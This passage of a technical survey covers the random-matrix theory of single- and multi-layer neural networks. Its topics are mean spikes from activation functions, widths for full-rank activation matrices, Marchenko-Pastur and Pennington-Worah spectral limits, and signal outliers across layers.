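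| Activation function | Share of energy in the mean | Predicted bound | Measured stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 64% | 1.57 | 1.56 |
| ReLU | 32% | 3.14 | 3.09 |
| GELU | 19% | 5.35 | 5.16 |
| SiLU | 12% | 8.33 | 7.86 |
| tanh | 0 | none | 50.66 |

The four measured values with a finite prediction are all below it, by at most 6 per cent. The formula is therefore a good estimate of the stable rank at initialisation as well as an upper limit.

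The gap is largest where the spike is weakest, which the finite size of the matrix can explain. The random part of Y also adds some energy to the longest direction, and this matters more when the mean is small. When the inputs are perpendicular, the entries of Y are independent, and a first-order correction divides the predicted bound s by 1 + (s − 1)(1/m + 1/n). For 256 neurons and 256 inputs, this gives 1.56, 3.09, 5.17 and 7.88, all within 0.02 of Everett's measurements.

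The numbers for GELU and SiLU hold only at the scale Everett used, where the inputs to the activation function have variance 1. As those inputs grow, both functions act more like ReLU, and the bound falls towards π. As they shrink, both functions act almost linearly, and the bound grows without limit. The scale of the initial weights therefore changes the strength of the spike, which it does not do for ReLU.

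### Activation functions without a spike

A centred activation function, such as tanh, has an average output of zero on Gaussian input, so E[y] is zero, the bound is uninformative, and K has no constant part. For 100 perpendicular unit inputs, K is a multiple of the identity under tanh, and the stable rank is 100. Everett's measured value of 50.66 is lower than the width of 256 because random matrices of finite size have uneven singular values even without a spike. For example, a 256 by 256 matrix of independent mean-zero numbers has a stable rank of about 64.

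But tanh does not remove a spike that the inputs already have. Suppose the 100 unit inputs are all at 60 degrees to one another because they share a large common component. Their stable rank is 1.98, and a wide tanh layer raises it only to about 2.1 because tanh is mostly linear at this scale. Davis and Drusvyatskiy also note that certain centred activations pass on a spike present in the data but avoid the additional one caused by the mean.

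Gated units achieve something similar by multiplication. SwiGLU, a common choice in current language models, has two weight vectors per neuron and computes SiLU(w₁·x) × (w₂·x). The second factor is positive or negative with equal probability and independent of the first, so the average over the weights is zero even though SiLU is not centred. Because of this independence, the kernel is also a product:

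K(x, x′) = K_SiLU(x, x′) × (x·x′).

The constant part of the SiLU kernel, which would otherwise produce the spike, becomes a multiple of x·x′. The kernel is zero for perpendicular inputs, as it is for tanh.

When Davis and Drusvyatskiy replaced ReLU with SwiGLU in a regression experiment on random features, the spike disappeared and the stable rank was much higher, which reversed the ranking of the two optimisers they were comparing. They say that the stable rank of such a layer grows in proportion to its width. For this to hold, the number of inputs and their dimension must also grow, because for a fixed set of inputs the stable rank converges to a limit set by K.

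SwiGLU's mean is not quite zero if one fixes the weights and averages over inputs instead. For Gaussian inputs, a neuron's average output is proportional to the cosine between its weight vectors w₁ and w₂. For random vectors in 256 dimensions, this cosine is typically about 1/16, which puts roughly 0.3 per cent of the energy into the mean. Everett detected this nonzero mean by varying the number of test inputs. With more inputs, tanh's apparent mean shrank, as sampling noise does, while SwiGLU's stayed the same.

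### What remains after subtracting the mean

For ReLU, one can also subtract the mean explicitly, for example by subtracting each column's average over the neurons from that column of Y. In a wide layer, this average is 0.399 times the length of the input, so the subtraction removes the whole spike. In the example with 100 perpendicular inputs, it leaves 100 equal eigenvalues of 0.34, and all four measures are 100.

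Another way to remove the spike is to subtract the average representation over the inputs from every column. This leaves 99 equal eigenvalues and a zero, so the measures are 99. It works this well only because the inputs have equal lengths. Each column's component along the spike is proportional to its input's length, so subtracting the same average from them all can't fully remove the spike when the lengths vary. If half the inputs have length 1 and the other half length 3, a fifth of the spike's energy remains.

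The mean has to be subtracted after the activation function because, as Everett points out, ReLU's output has a nonzero mean even if its input is centred. Rescaling each column to a fixed length does not help, since it does not change the column's 56-degree angle to the all-ones vector.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories*, Holtzman, Krotov and Hanin (2026) trained networks that retrieve stored patterns to remove noise from data. These networks use the same weight matrix twice, once before the activation function and once, transposed, after it. They found that with ReLU, training was stable only if they subtracted the average over the neurons both before and after the activation function. Otherwise training could diverge, and learning rates tuned on small models did not carry over to larger ones.

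Subtracting the mean leaves the linear and higher-order parts of the kernel. If the inputs share a common direction, the linear part still has a spike along it. The quadratic part can also produce outliers. Benigni and Péché (2022), in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*, analyse these for random weights and random inputs with independent mean-zero entries. They warn that very large and typically uninformative eigenvalues may appear if the activation function is not centred. With a centred function, the largest eigenvalue converges to the edge of the bulk if the quadratic coefficient is zero, as it is for tanh. Otherwise, one or two eigenvalues may separate from the bulk.

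These outliers come from small differences in the lengths of the inputs and weight vectors. Take σ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, whose average is zero when z has variance 1. If an input is slightly longer than average, the variance of z is above 1 and the average output is slightly positive, while a shorter input gives a slightly negative average. This leaves a weak common pattern in Y, and differences in the lengths of the weight vectors produce another in the same way.

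Benigni and Péché illustrate this with ten times as many inputs as neurons or dimensions. Every input entry is 1 or −1, so the inputs all have the same length. When the weights are also 1 or −1, there is no outlier eigenvalue. When they replace three quarters of the weight distribution with a Gaussian, one eigenvalue separates from the bulk, and with fully Gaussian weights it moves further out.

For ReLU with its mean subtracted, this effect is too weak to see in a wide layer. With n random unit inputs in d dimensions, the quadratic part contributes about n/(4πd) in the common direction. The linear part has at most d nonzero eigenvalues that sum to n/4, so the largest is at least n/(4d), which is greater than the quadratic contribution.

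## How many random neurons are needed for an activation matrix of full rank?

Without an activation function, the rank of WX cannot exceed the rank of X, which is at most the input dimension d, however wide the layer is. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* that with Gaussian weights, the rank of WX equals the smaller of the width m and the rank of X, with probability one. For a thousand inputs that span 10 dimensions, the rank is 10 whether the layer has ten neurons or a million.

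An activation function removes this ceiling by bending the set of possible rows. Cullen and colleagues give an example with two one-dimensional inputs, 1 and 2, and the exponential function as σ. A neuron with weight w forms the sums w and 2w, so every row of WX lies on one line through the origin. The corresponding row of Y is (eʷ, e²ʷ), or (u, u²) with u = eʷ. These points lie on a parabola, and any two different ones are linearly independent. Two neurons with different weights therefore give Y rank 2, although X has rank 1.

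Y can have rank at most n, the number of inputs. If it has rank n, the outputs Yᵀv of a linear readout, where v is a vector with m entries, fill the whole n-dimensional space. The readout can then memorise the data, because for any n labels, even random ones, some v reproduces them exactly, though the same v may not work well on new inputs. Rank n requires at least n neurons.

*Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) proves that a wide enough random layer makes two given sets linearly separable. This is weaker than full rank, which gives separability for every labelling of the data. The paper's first bound on the width grows exponentially with d.

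### Polynomials fail and smooth functions succeed

No width is enough if σ is the square. In two dimensions,

(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)² = w₁²x₁² + 2w₁w₂x₁x₂ + w₂²x₂²,

so an input affects the layer only through the three numbers x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². Y is then the product of an m by 3 matrix and a 3 by n matrix, and its rank is at most 3. In d dimensions there are d(d+1)/2 such products. For d = 10 that is 55, so a layer of squaring neurons cannot memorise arbitrary labels on 56 inputs, however wide it is. The power tᵠ has the ceiling (d+q−1)!/(q!(d−1)!), which is 715 for d = 10 and q = 4. A general polynomial can at most add up the ceilings of its powers.

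Smooth functions that are not polynomials do much better. Cullen and colleagues consider analytic activation functions, which equal their power series near every point. Suppose the existing rows of Y do not span all the rows that some choice of weights could produce. Then some vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ) is perpendicular to the existing rows but not to every possible row. The sum a₁σ(w·x₁) + … + aₙσ(w·xₙ) is an analytic function of w that is not zero everywhere, so it is nonzero with probability 1 when w is Gaussian. The next neuron's row is then not perpendicular to a, so it adds a new direction.

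For tanh, the possible rows span all n dimensions as long as no input is zero and no two inputs lie on the same line through the origin. This is because the power series of tanh contains every odd power, and sufficiently high powers of w·x₁, …, w·xₙ are linearly independent as functions of w. So n tanh neurons give an activation matrix of full rank for n such inputs, no matter how close together the inputs are. The same holds for GELU and SiLU.

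ReLU has a kink at zero and the sign function has a jump there, so neither is analytic. The sum can then be zero for a whole region of weights and nonzero elsewhere, and a new neuron may not increase the rank.

### Close inputs need more neurons

If two inputs are at an angle θ of 0.1 radians, about 6 degrees, and each neuron outputs the sign of its weighted sum, a neuron gives the inputs different outputs only if the hyperplane perpendicular to its weight vector passes between them. This has probability θ/π, or 3.2 per cent. If no neuron gives them different outputs, the two columns of Y are identical and the rank is 1. The probability of this with m neurons is (1 − θ/π)ᵐ, which first falls below 1 per cent at m = 143. At an angle of 0.01 radians, it first falls below 1 per cent at m = 1,445.

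With ReLU, two close inputs need few neurons for full rank, because two neurons that are active on both already give independent rows. Three close inputs can need many more. Suppose they have equal length and lie in a plane, with x₀ in the middle and x₊ and x₋ at an angle θ on either side. Then x₊ + x₋ = 2cos(θ) x₀, and every neuron's weighted sums satisfy the same equation. If a neuron is active on both outer inputs, or on neither, its outputs satisfy the equation too. Only a neuron that is active on exactly one of the outer inputs can raise the rank from 2 to 3. A random neuron does this with probability 2θ/π, so at θ = 0.1 the layer needs about 70 neurons to reach rank 3 with 99 per cent probability.

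Nearly opposite inputs also cause difficulties. Under the sign function, x and −x give opposite columns. Under ReLU, one opposite pair is harmless, but the inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) together with their opposites never give a matrix of rank 6, because the output for x minus the output for −x is always w·x, and the three values of w·x are linearly dependent.

### A width that does not depend on the dimension

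*Rank Lifting and Random Non-Linear Maps* (Drago, Bucarelli et al., 2026) began the quantitative study of this question, for threshold neurons with Gaussian weights and no bias. Each input x defines a hyperplane in weight space, the set of w with w·x = 0, and a neuron's output for x changes when its weights cross that hyperplane. Together the hyperplanes cut the sphere of weight directions into regions, and all the weights in one region produce the same row of Y. The paper bounds the sizes of these regions from below. The resulting width is linear in n for d = 2 and polynomial for d = 3, but in general dimension it grows exponentially with n and in proportion to √d.

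In September 2026, Becchetti and colleagues replaced the exponential by a linear bound and removed d altogether. (Luca Becchetti is an author of both papers.) Assume that every two inputs are at least θ and at most π − θ apart. For the sign and step functions, ReLU, leaky ReLU and powers of ReLU, Y has rank n with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (8π/θ) · max{n, 4 ln(1/δ)}.

For 1,000 inputs at least 0.1 radians apart, the formula requires about 251,000 neurons. Its constants are larger than necessary. For the two sign inputs above and δ = 0.01, it requires about 4,600 neurons, but 143 are enough.

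The proof adds neurons one at a time. Suppose the rows so far span fewer than n dimensions. Then some nonzero vector a is perpendicular to all of them, and a new neuron with weights w adds a direction whenever

F(w) = a₁σ(w·x₁) + … + aₙσ(w·xₙ)

is not zero. Becchetti and colleagues show that this happens with probability at least θ/(4π), whatever a is.

Let k be the number of nonzero entries of a. The hyperplanes of the k corresponding inputs cut the weight space into chambers. Inside a chamber, none of the k weighted sums changes sign, so F is constant there if σ is the sign function and linear if σ is ReLU. In each chamber, F is therefore either zero everywhere or nonzero almost everywhere.

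F cannot be zero throughout two neighbouring chambers, because crossing the wall between them changes the formula for only one term. With the sign function, F jumps by 2aᵢ. With ReLU, F gains or loses the term aᵢ(w·xᵢ), which is nonzero away from the wall. For higher powers of ReLU, F could be zero on both sides only if the two halves of σ formed a single power tᵠ, which is the polynomial case that fails anyway. Becchetti and colleagues acknowledge help from ChatGPT in extending this step beyond the sign function.

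The remaining step is to show that a random w can often be paired with a vector in a neighbouring chamber. We add to w an independent Gaussian vector multiplied by θ/k, then rescale the sum to get a vector w′ with the same distribution as w. If exactly one wall separates w and w′, F is nonzero for at least one of them. Because they have the same distribution, the probability that F(w) is nonzero is at least half the probability that exactly one wall separates them.

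The step crosses any given wall with probability about θ/(πk), so the expected number of crossings is about θ/π. The step size matters because a longer step would often cross several walls and a shorter one would usually cross none. The minimum angle between inputs keeps the walls from being nearly parallel, so the probability of crossing any two given walls is at most θ/(2πk²). Correcting for all pairs still leaves a probability of at least θ/(2π) for exactly one crossing, and half of that is θ/(4π).

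Each new neuron thus increases the rank by one with probability at least θ/(4π) until the rank reaches n. Reaching rank n therefore takes at most 4πn/θ neurons on average. With twice that number, m = 8πn/θ, the probability that the rank is still below n is at most e^(−mθ/(32π)).

At least n neurons are necessary for any activation function. The examples with two inputs for sign and three for ReLU show that, in the worst case, on the order of ln(1/δ)/θ neurons are also necessary. The bound therefore has the right dependence on n when the angle is fixed, and on θ and δ when the number of inputs is fixed. It remains open whether a large set of close inputs can require n/θ neurons, or whether a number closer to n plus a multiple of 1/θ would be enough.

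### A claimed loss of 36 per cent

Makwana (2025), in the preprint *Some Theoretical Results on Layerwise Effective Dimension Oscillations*, reaches a very different conclusion about ReLU. Makwana claims that a layer with Gaussian weights and many more neurons than inputs has an expected rank of about 2n/π, even if the n inputs are linearly independent. A single layer would then lose about 36 per cent of the rank. Makwana also predicts that the rank recovers in later layers and has "revival" peaks at certain depths.

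The proof counts "collisions", which Makwana defines as pairs of inputs with identical columns in Y. Identical columns would lower the rank, but the proof uses the probability that two inputs have weighted sums of the same sign at one neuron. If both sums are positive, ReLU passes them on unchanged, and they are almost never equal. Identical columns would require every neuron in the layer to output zero for both inputs. For two perpendicular inputs, the probability of this is 1/4 at each neuron and 1/4ᵐ across all m neurons.

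The probability 1 − 2/π is wrong even for one neuron. Two inputs at angle θ get equal signs with probability 1 − θ/π, which is 1/2 for perpendicular inputs. Makwana writes 2θ/π in place of θ/π and then drops the angle. The proof also counts the lost dimensions incorrectly. It adds the same probability over all pairs of inputs, which for 100 inputs gives an expected loss of about 1,800 dimensions out of 100. It then converts this sum to 36 using an algebraic identity that does not hold.

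For 100 perpendicular inputs, θ is π/2 and 1,600 neurons are enough for the theorem of Becchetti and colleagues to apply. The probability of a rank below 100 is then at most e⁻²⁵, or about one in 70 billion, whereas Makwana's formula predicts an average rank of 64. Makwana's intuition is that ReLU should reduce the rank because it sets about half the entries of Y to zero. Zeros do not reduce rank in general, since the identity matrix is mostly zeros and has full rank. The preprint's predictions about revival in deeper layers start from the same formula and have no other support.

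### How far is the smallest singular value from zero?

Measures like the effective rank are much harder to raise than the exact rank, as Simon argues in *It's hard to turn a low-rank matrix into a high-rank matrix*. For memorisation, the shortest readout vector v that reproduces a label vector y has length at most |y|/sₙ, where sₙ is the smallest singular value of the activation matrix, and exactly this length for the least favourable labels. Long readout vectors amplify small changes in the representations.

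For the three ReLU inputs at θ = 0.1, the kernel matrix K has eigenvalues of about 1.49, 0.0095 and 0.00007. In a wide layer, fitting labels in the proportions 1, −2, 1 therefore takes a readout vector about 145 times as long as fitting equal labels with the same Euclidean norm. At θ = 0.01 with 10,000 neurons, about 64 neurons break the linear relation, so the exact rank is 3 with near certainty. But the smallest singular value is about 0.0002 times the largest. Numerical libraries commonly set their rank cutoff in proportion to the larger matrix dimension. In 32-bit arithmetic, the cutoff here is 0.0012 times the largest singular value, so the computed rank would be 2.

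Becchetti and colleagues bound the smallest eigenvalue of K from below for any inputs of length 1 that satisfy the angle condition. The bound depends on the degree q of the activation function, which is the power of c that comes out when one multiplies the input by a positive number c. Constants are left out of the table, and logarithms also from its last two columns:

| Activation function | Degree q | Smallest eigenvalue of K is at least | Width for full rank | Width for a quarter of K's smallest eigenvalue |
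|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, step | 0 | θ/(log n)^(1/2) | n/θ | n/θ |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | 1 | θ³/(log n)^(3/2) | n/θ | n/θ³ |
| Square of ReLU | 2 | θ⁵/(log n)^(5/2) | n/θ | n/θ⁵ |

The degree of σ does not affect the width needed for full rank, but it strongly affects the smallest eigenvalue. For a single input of length 1, if σ is the q-th power of ReLU, Y has rank 1 as soon as one neuron has a nonzero output, which happens with probability 1 − 2⁻ᵐ for m neurons. For large q, however, most of the average squared output comes from rare neurons with very large outputs. Becchetti and colleagues prove that the width needed to reach a quarter of this average grows exponentially with q.

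The bound on K comes from expanding the kernel as a power series in the entrywise powers of XᵀX, with coefficients aₖ². No term has negative eigenvalues, so dropping terms cannot raise the smallest eigenvalue. Becchetti and colleagues drop all terms below some degree N and keep the tail. Each diagonal entry of the tail is the sum of the aₖ² from N onwards, and each off-diagonal entry is at most (cos θ)ᴺ times as large in absolute value. If N is large enough, the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row add up to at most half the diagonal entry. Gershgorin's circle theorem places every eigenvalue within that distance of a diagonal entry, so every eigenvalue of the tail is at least half its diagonal entry.

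For 1,000 inputs at least 0.1 radians apart, the required degree is N = 1,518. The sign function has 1.3 per cent of its energy at or above that degree, so the smallest eigenvalue of its kernel matrix is at least 0.0065. ReLU has about 0.00014 per cent of its energy there, so the lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue is 0.00000036.

In general, N is of order log(n)/θ², and the energy beyond degree N shrinks like N^(−(q + 1/2)). Combining the two gives the middle column of the table. A jump in the activation function leaves more energy in the high degrees than a kink does, and the high degrees distinguish two nearly parallel inputs.

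### Random inputs and trained hidden weights

Inputs drawn at random in high dimension are far from this worst case, because nearly all pairs are close to perpendicular. *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar, 2020) studies deep ReLU networks on such data. The neural tangent kernel at initialisation is a sum of Gram matrices, one for each layer of weights, and the readout layer contributes YᵀY, where Y holds the activations of the last hidden layer. None of these matrices has negative eigenvalues, so any lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of YᵀY also holds for the sum.

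Nguyen and colleagues show that when inputs have squared length about d, the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel is also of order d. This is a constant fraction of a typical diagonal entry, whereas the worst-case bounds shrink with the angle between inputs. Nguyen and colleagues use only one degree r of the Hermite expansion instead of a whole tail. For n = d² inputs, r = 6 is enough, and ReLU's squared coefficient at that degree is 0.002. The bound holds with high probability as long as n grows no faster than some power of d.

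A direct comparison with the infinite-width limit assumes that every layer has width at least of order n⁴. Nguyen and colleagues need only one hidden layer with width of order n, up to logarithmic factors, in a network of any depth. The other layers can be much narrower, provided that none before the wide one is exponentially narrow. Such a network can fit any n labels as closely as one likes. The proof shows that suitable weights exist near a random start, so this result is weaker than the exact-rank theorem, in which only the readout changes.

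Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, removed the assumptions that the data are random and that d grows at least like the logarithm of n. They state their bounds in terms of the distance δ between inputs. According to the comparison in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026), the bound for a network with one hidden layer is of order δ²/d³, which is weak in high dimension.

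Zhao Song's *Tight Worst-Case Bounds for the Smallest Eigenvalue of ReLU NTK Gram Matrices* (2026) gives a bound of order θ/√(log n), independent of d, on the smallest eigenvalue of the part of the kernel that comes from the hidden weights. A matching example shows that no better rate is possible. Becchetti and colleagues explain that this is consistent with their θ³ rate for ReLU because the hidden-weight part depends on the derivative of ReLU, the step function, whose high-degree coefficients decay like k^(−3/2), compared with k^(−5/2) for ReLU itself.

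They write that their argument does not settle whether θ³/(log n)^(3/2) is the true worst case for Y itself. For the three inputs in a plane, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is about 0.07θ³ when θ is small, so the power of θ is correct and only the dependence on n can still improve. In a very wide ReLU network, near-duplicate inputs with different labels are therefore much harder to fit by training the readout alone than by training the hidden weights as well.

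## How are the remaining singular values distributed?

Near-duplicate inputs can push the smallest singular value almost to zero. If the inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another, random matrix theory can predict the whole distribution of singular values, apart from a few outliers. The predictions hold in the proportional regime, where d, n and m all grow while the ratios between them stay fixed. In this regime, the distribution of the eigenvalues of YᵀY/m converges to a fixed limit, even though the matrix itself does not converge to K.

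### The Marchenko-Pastur law

The simplest case is a matrix Y of pure noise, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. K is then the identity, so in a very wide layer every eigenvalue of YᵀY/m is 1. At finite width the eigenvalues spread out around 1, and the amount depends only on the ratio γ = n/m. For n ≤ m their density at x is

√((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx), with a = (1 − √γ)² and b = (1 + √γ)²,

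and there are none outside the interval from a to b. This is the Marchenko-Pastur law, which dates from 1967. If n > m, a fraction 1 − m/n of the eigenvalues are exactly zero and the formula describes the others.

| Neurons | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Participation ratio | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = n | 0 | 4 | 0.50 n | 0.25 n |
| m = 2n | 0.09 | 2.91 | 0.67 n | 0.34 n |
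| m = 4n | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.80 n | 0.44 n |
| m = 100n | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.99 n | 0.83 n |

When the layer has as many neurons as inputs, the exact rank is n, but some singular values are close to zero. With four times as many neurons as inputs, the smallest singular value is half of its value in an infinitely wide layer.

### Two numbers describe the activation function

In a real layer the entries of Y depend on one another, because entries in the same row share a neuron's weights and entries in the same column share an input. Pennington and Worah derived the limiting distribution for Gaussian weights, Gaussian inputs and a centred activation function. The distribution solves a quartic equation that depends only on the ratios between d, n and m and on two numbers, E[σ²] and (E[σ′])², where the expectations are over a Gaussian argument.

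When the argument has variance 1, integration by parts gives E[σ′(z)] = E[zσ(z)], which is the linear coefficient a₁ in the Hermite expansion of σ. So (E[σ′])² is the energy of the linear part and E[σ²] is the total energy. The limit does not depend on how the rest of the energy is divided among the quadratic, cubic and higher parts.

The proof uses the averages of powers of the eigenvalues. Each average is a sum of products of entries of Y along closed walks that alternate between neurons and inputs. A walk that goes along an entry and straight back contributes that entry squared, with mean E[σ²]. A longer loop, say from neuron 1 to input 1, neuron 2, input 2 and back, multiplies four different entries. The linear parts of those entries have an expected product of order 1/d. The quadratic parts have an expected product of order 1/d², which contributes negligibly to the sum when n and m are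 proportional to d.

Benigni and Péché (2019), in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, proved the result rigorously and extended it to other distributions of weights and inputs, for real analytic activation functions. They also point out that the limit doesn't require centring σ. Without centring, Y gains a rank-one matrix, which produces the mean spike but doesn't change the limiting distribution of the other eigenvalues.

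A more intuitive form of the limit comes from Péché (2019), in *A note on the Pennington-Worah distribution*. The eigenvalue distribution is the same as that of the linear model

a₁WX + √r Z, with r = a₂² + a₃² + …,

where Z is a matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers and the inputs have length about 1. For ReLU with its mean subtracted, the linear part has variance 0.25 and the noise has variance 0.091. Nothing in the layer is actually noisy, since WX determines Y completely. But the nonlinear part of Y is uncorrelated with the linear part, and its entries are nearly uncorrelated with one another, so it affects the bulk as independent noise would.

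The model gives a short formula for the participation ratio (PR). If c is the linear part's share of the energy after centring, then in the limit

1/PR = 1/n + 1/m + c²/d.

For ReLU, c is 0.73. A layer therefore has a low participation ratio if it has few inputs, few neurons or few input dimensions, though the number of input dimensions matters less when the activation function is more strongly nonlinear. With n = 200 and d = 100, a very wide layer has a participation ratio of 67 without an activation function, 73 with tanh, and 96 with centred ReLU. With only 200 neurons, these ratios fall to 50, 54 and 65.

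Pennington and Worah applied their formula to memorisation by training a readout on random features to reproduce given targets, with a penalty on large weights. For a fixed penalty, the training error was lower when the linear share was smaller. A linear layer with half as many input dimensions as inputs could not fit the targets even with very little penalty, because its rank was too low. Their numerical experiments each used a different, randomly chosen activation function, and the results still fell on the predicted curves.

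### Two hundred inputs in 100 dimensions

One example is 200 random inputs of length 1 in 100 dimensions, passed through a ReLU layer so wide that only K matters. X has rank 100, so 100 of the 200 eigenvalues of XᵀX are zero. The other 100 must add up to 200, so they average 2, and the Marchenko-Pastur law puts them between about 0.17 and 5.8.

The constant part of K contributes one eigenvalue of 200/(2π), which is about 32, and the linear part contributes 100 eigenvalues that average 0.5. The rest of K raises every eigenvalue by about 0.091. K therefore has one eigenvalue near 32, about 100 that average 0.59 and range from 0.13 to 1.55, and about 100 near 0.09.

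ReLU thus almost evenly fills the 100 directions that WX leaves empty. These directions hold about 9 per cent of the energy, and the cloud of representations is about 40 per cent as long along them as along a typical direction already present in WX. The low group ranges from roughly 0.07 to 0.11 because the cosines between the inputs are around 0.1, so their squares are small but not zero. This range narrows if d and n grow together.

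In this example the filled directions form a flat plateau because the inputs are spread evenly over all 100 dimensions. The covariance eigenvalues of real data often decay like a power law. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) analyzes how random weights and a polynomial activation function transform such a spectrum. When the layer is wider than the input dimension, the nonlinearity can extend the data's power-law decay into the additional directions, across the full width of the layer.

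### Fixed inputs and several layers

Actual data sets do not have independent Gaussian entries. *A Random Matrix Approach to Neural Networks* (Louart, Liao and Couillet, 2017) instead allows X to be any fixed matrix of bounded norm and σ to be any function of bounded slope. The eigenvalues of YᵀY/m are then distributed as though each row of Y were a Gaussian vector with covariance K, so their distribution depends on X and σ only through K.

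To get from the eigenvalues of K to those of YᵀY/m, let g(z) be the average of 1/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues λ of YᵀY/m, where z is a complex number. This function, the Stieltjes transform, determines the distribution: the density at x is the imaginary part of g divided by π, as z approaches x from above. In the limit g solves

g(z) = average over the eigenvalues κ of K of 1 / (κ(1 − γ − γz g(z)) − z).

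The equation returns the eigenvalues of K if γ = n/m is zero, and the Marchenko-Pastur law if every κ is 1. In general, it spreads out the eigenvalues of K, more so for narrower layers. The participation ratio follows the same pattern as before, with 1/PR equal to 1/m plus the reciprocal of the participation ratio of K.

In *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020), Fan and Wang apply this step once per layer. They assume that the inputs are nearly perpendicular, have length close to 1 and form a matrix of bounded norm, and that σ is centred and scaled so that E[σ²] = 1. K can then be replaced by a₁²XᵀX + (1 − a₁²)I, where I is the identity matrix, when computing the eigenvalue distribution. Random layers preserve the near-perpendicularity, so each layer's output can serve as the next layer's input.

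In the recursion for the participation ratio (PR), each layer multiplies 1/PR − 1/n by c² and then adds 1/m. Without an activation function, c is 1, so 1/PR − 1/n grows by 1/m in every layer and the spread keeps falling. With ReLU, centred and rescaled in every layer, c² is 0.54 and 1/PR − 1/n levels off at about 2.2/m. If the layers have as many neurons as there are inputs, the participation ratio therefore settles near a third of n. The theorem covers any fixed number of layers as the widths grow, so it does not apply to networks whose depth is comparable to their width.

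Fan and Wang compared the predicted distribution with the one in random five-layer networks. The two agreed closely for 3,000 Gaussian inputs in 1,000 dimensions and layers of 6,000 neurons. Natural images resemble one another too much for the assumptions to hold, so Fan and Wang removed the ten leading principal components from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, after which the prediction also fitted. Without this step, the prediction still fitted the Gram matrix of the activations but not the neural tangent kernel.

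Later papers prove stronger results under weaker assumptions. Schröder, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic equivalent and error universality of deep random features learning*, require only that the activation function have a bounded slope, as centred ReLU does. Their theorem also covers averages that involve the eigenvectors, and they use it to predict the test error of a readout trained on a deep random network. They interpret the network as a linear one with noise added in each layer. Chouard (2023), in *Deterministic Equivalent of the Conjugate Kernel Matrix Associated to Artificial Neural Networks*, allows biases and non-differentiable activation functions, and bounds how fast the distribution converges as the matrices grow.

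If the width grows faster than n, YᵀY/m deviates from K only by an error of order √(n/m). Wang and Zhu showed that the eigenvalues of this error follow a semicircle if the linear coefficient is zero. Otherwise the distribution is a deformed semicircle that depends on the spectrum of XᵀX. One of their simulations has 1,900 inputs in 2,000 dimensions, 200,000 neurons and a centred, rescaled cosine as σ. The semicircle has a radius of 2√(n/m), or about 0.19. Even with about a hundred neurons per input, the eigenvalues can therefore be off by about a fifth of their average.

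### Outliers that carry signal from the data

*Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks* (Wang, Wu and Fan, 2024) models inputs that belong to classes as a few signals plus Gaussian noise. Each signal is a pattern over the n inputs, such as which of them belong to a particular class, multiplied by a strength θ and a direction in the input space. A signal gives XᵀX an eigenvalue outside the bulk if θ is greater than (n/d)^(1/4), but not if θ is smaller. The eigenvector for that eigenvalue partly matches the pattern. This threshold is called the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

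A similar threshold applies at every random layer. A layer either passes an outlier on, with a less accurate eigenvector, or absorbs it into the bulk. One of the paper's illustrations has 5,000 inputs, an input dimension and layer widths of 15,000, an arctangent activation function, and signals of strength 2.0, 1.18 and 1.0. The formulas give these squared cosines between the outlier's eigenvector and the true pattern:

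| Signal strength | Inputs | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.32 | absorbed |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | absorbed | absorbed |

All three signals are visible in the raw data, but only the strongest is still visible after two random layers. The other two are lost because the layers have limited width. In a layer with far more neurons than inputs, the outlier's eigenvector stays almost unchanged.

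If the linear coefficient a₁ is zero, as it is for the centred absolute value, the limiting distribution is exactly the Marchenko-Pastur law. Pennington and Worah conjectured that this remains true through many layers. They also hypothesised that such activation functions might speed up training because the singular values would not become more skewed. Benigni and Péché proved the conjecture for bounded analytic functions, and Fan and Wang proved it for fixed inputs.

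However, the distribution stays the same only because it no longer depends on the data. Wang and colleagues note that with a₁ = 0, signals of bounded strength do not produce outliers in the next layer. Keeping the spectrum even can therefore mean losing the signal, so the suggested benefit for training is doubtful.

### When the nonlinear part is not noise

For ReLU, the quadratic part makes up 88 per cent of what the linear-plus-noise model treats as noise. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (Cranston, Kemp and colleagues, 2026) tests when the quadratic part matters, using data arranged as in the XOR problem. Each class consists of two clusters at opposite ends of an axis, and the two axes are perpendicular. Both classes have mean zero, so no linear function of the inputs can separate them, but a quadratic one can.

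In the proportional regime, with a signal of fixed strength and random weights, the Gram matrix has outliers whose eigenvectors distinguish the four clusters but are perpendicular to the class labels in the limit. A simulation with 5,000 inputs, 15,000 dimensions and 15,000 ReLU neurons agrees with this. When the inputs are plotted along the two leading eigenvectors, they still form the XOR pattern, so no straight line separates the two classes. Such a layer can have full rank, so a readout could memorise the labels of these 5,000 inputs, even though none of the dominant directions aligns with the labels.

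Cranston and colleagues find three changes that can produce an outlier aligned with the labels:

- The squared signal strength grows like √n.
- The weights contain a component aligned with the task, as they might after some training.
- The number of inputs grows like d² instead of d.

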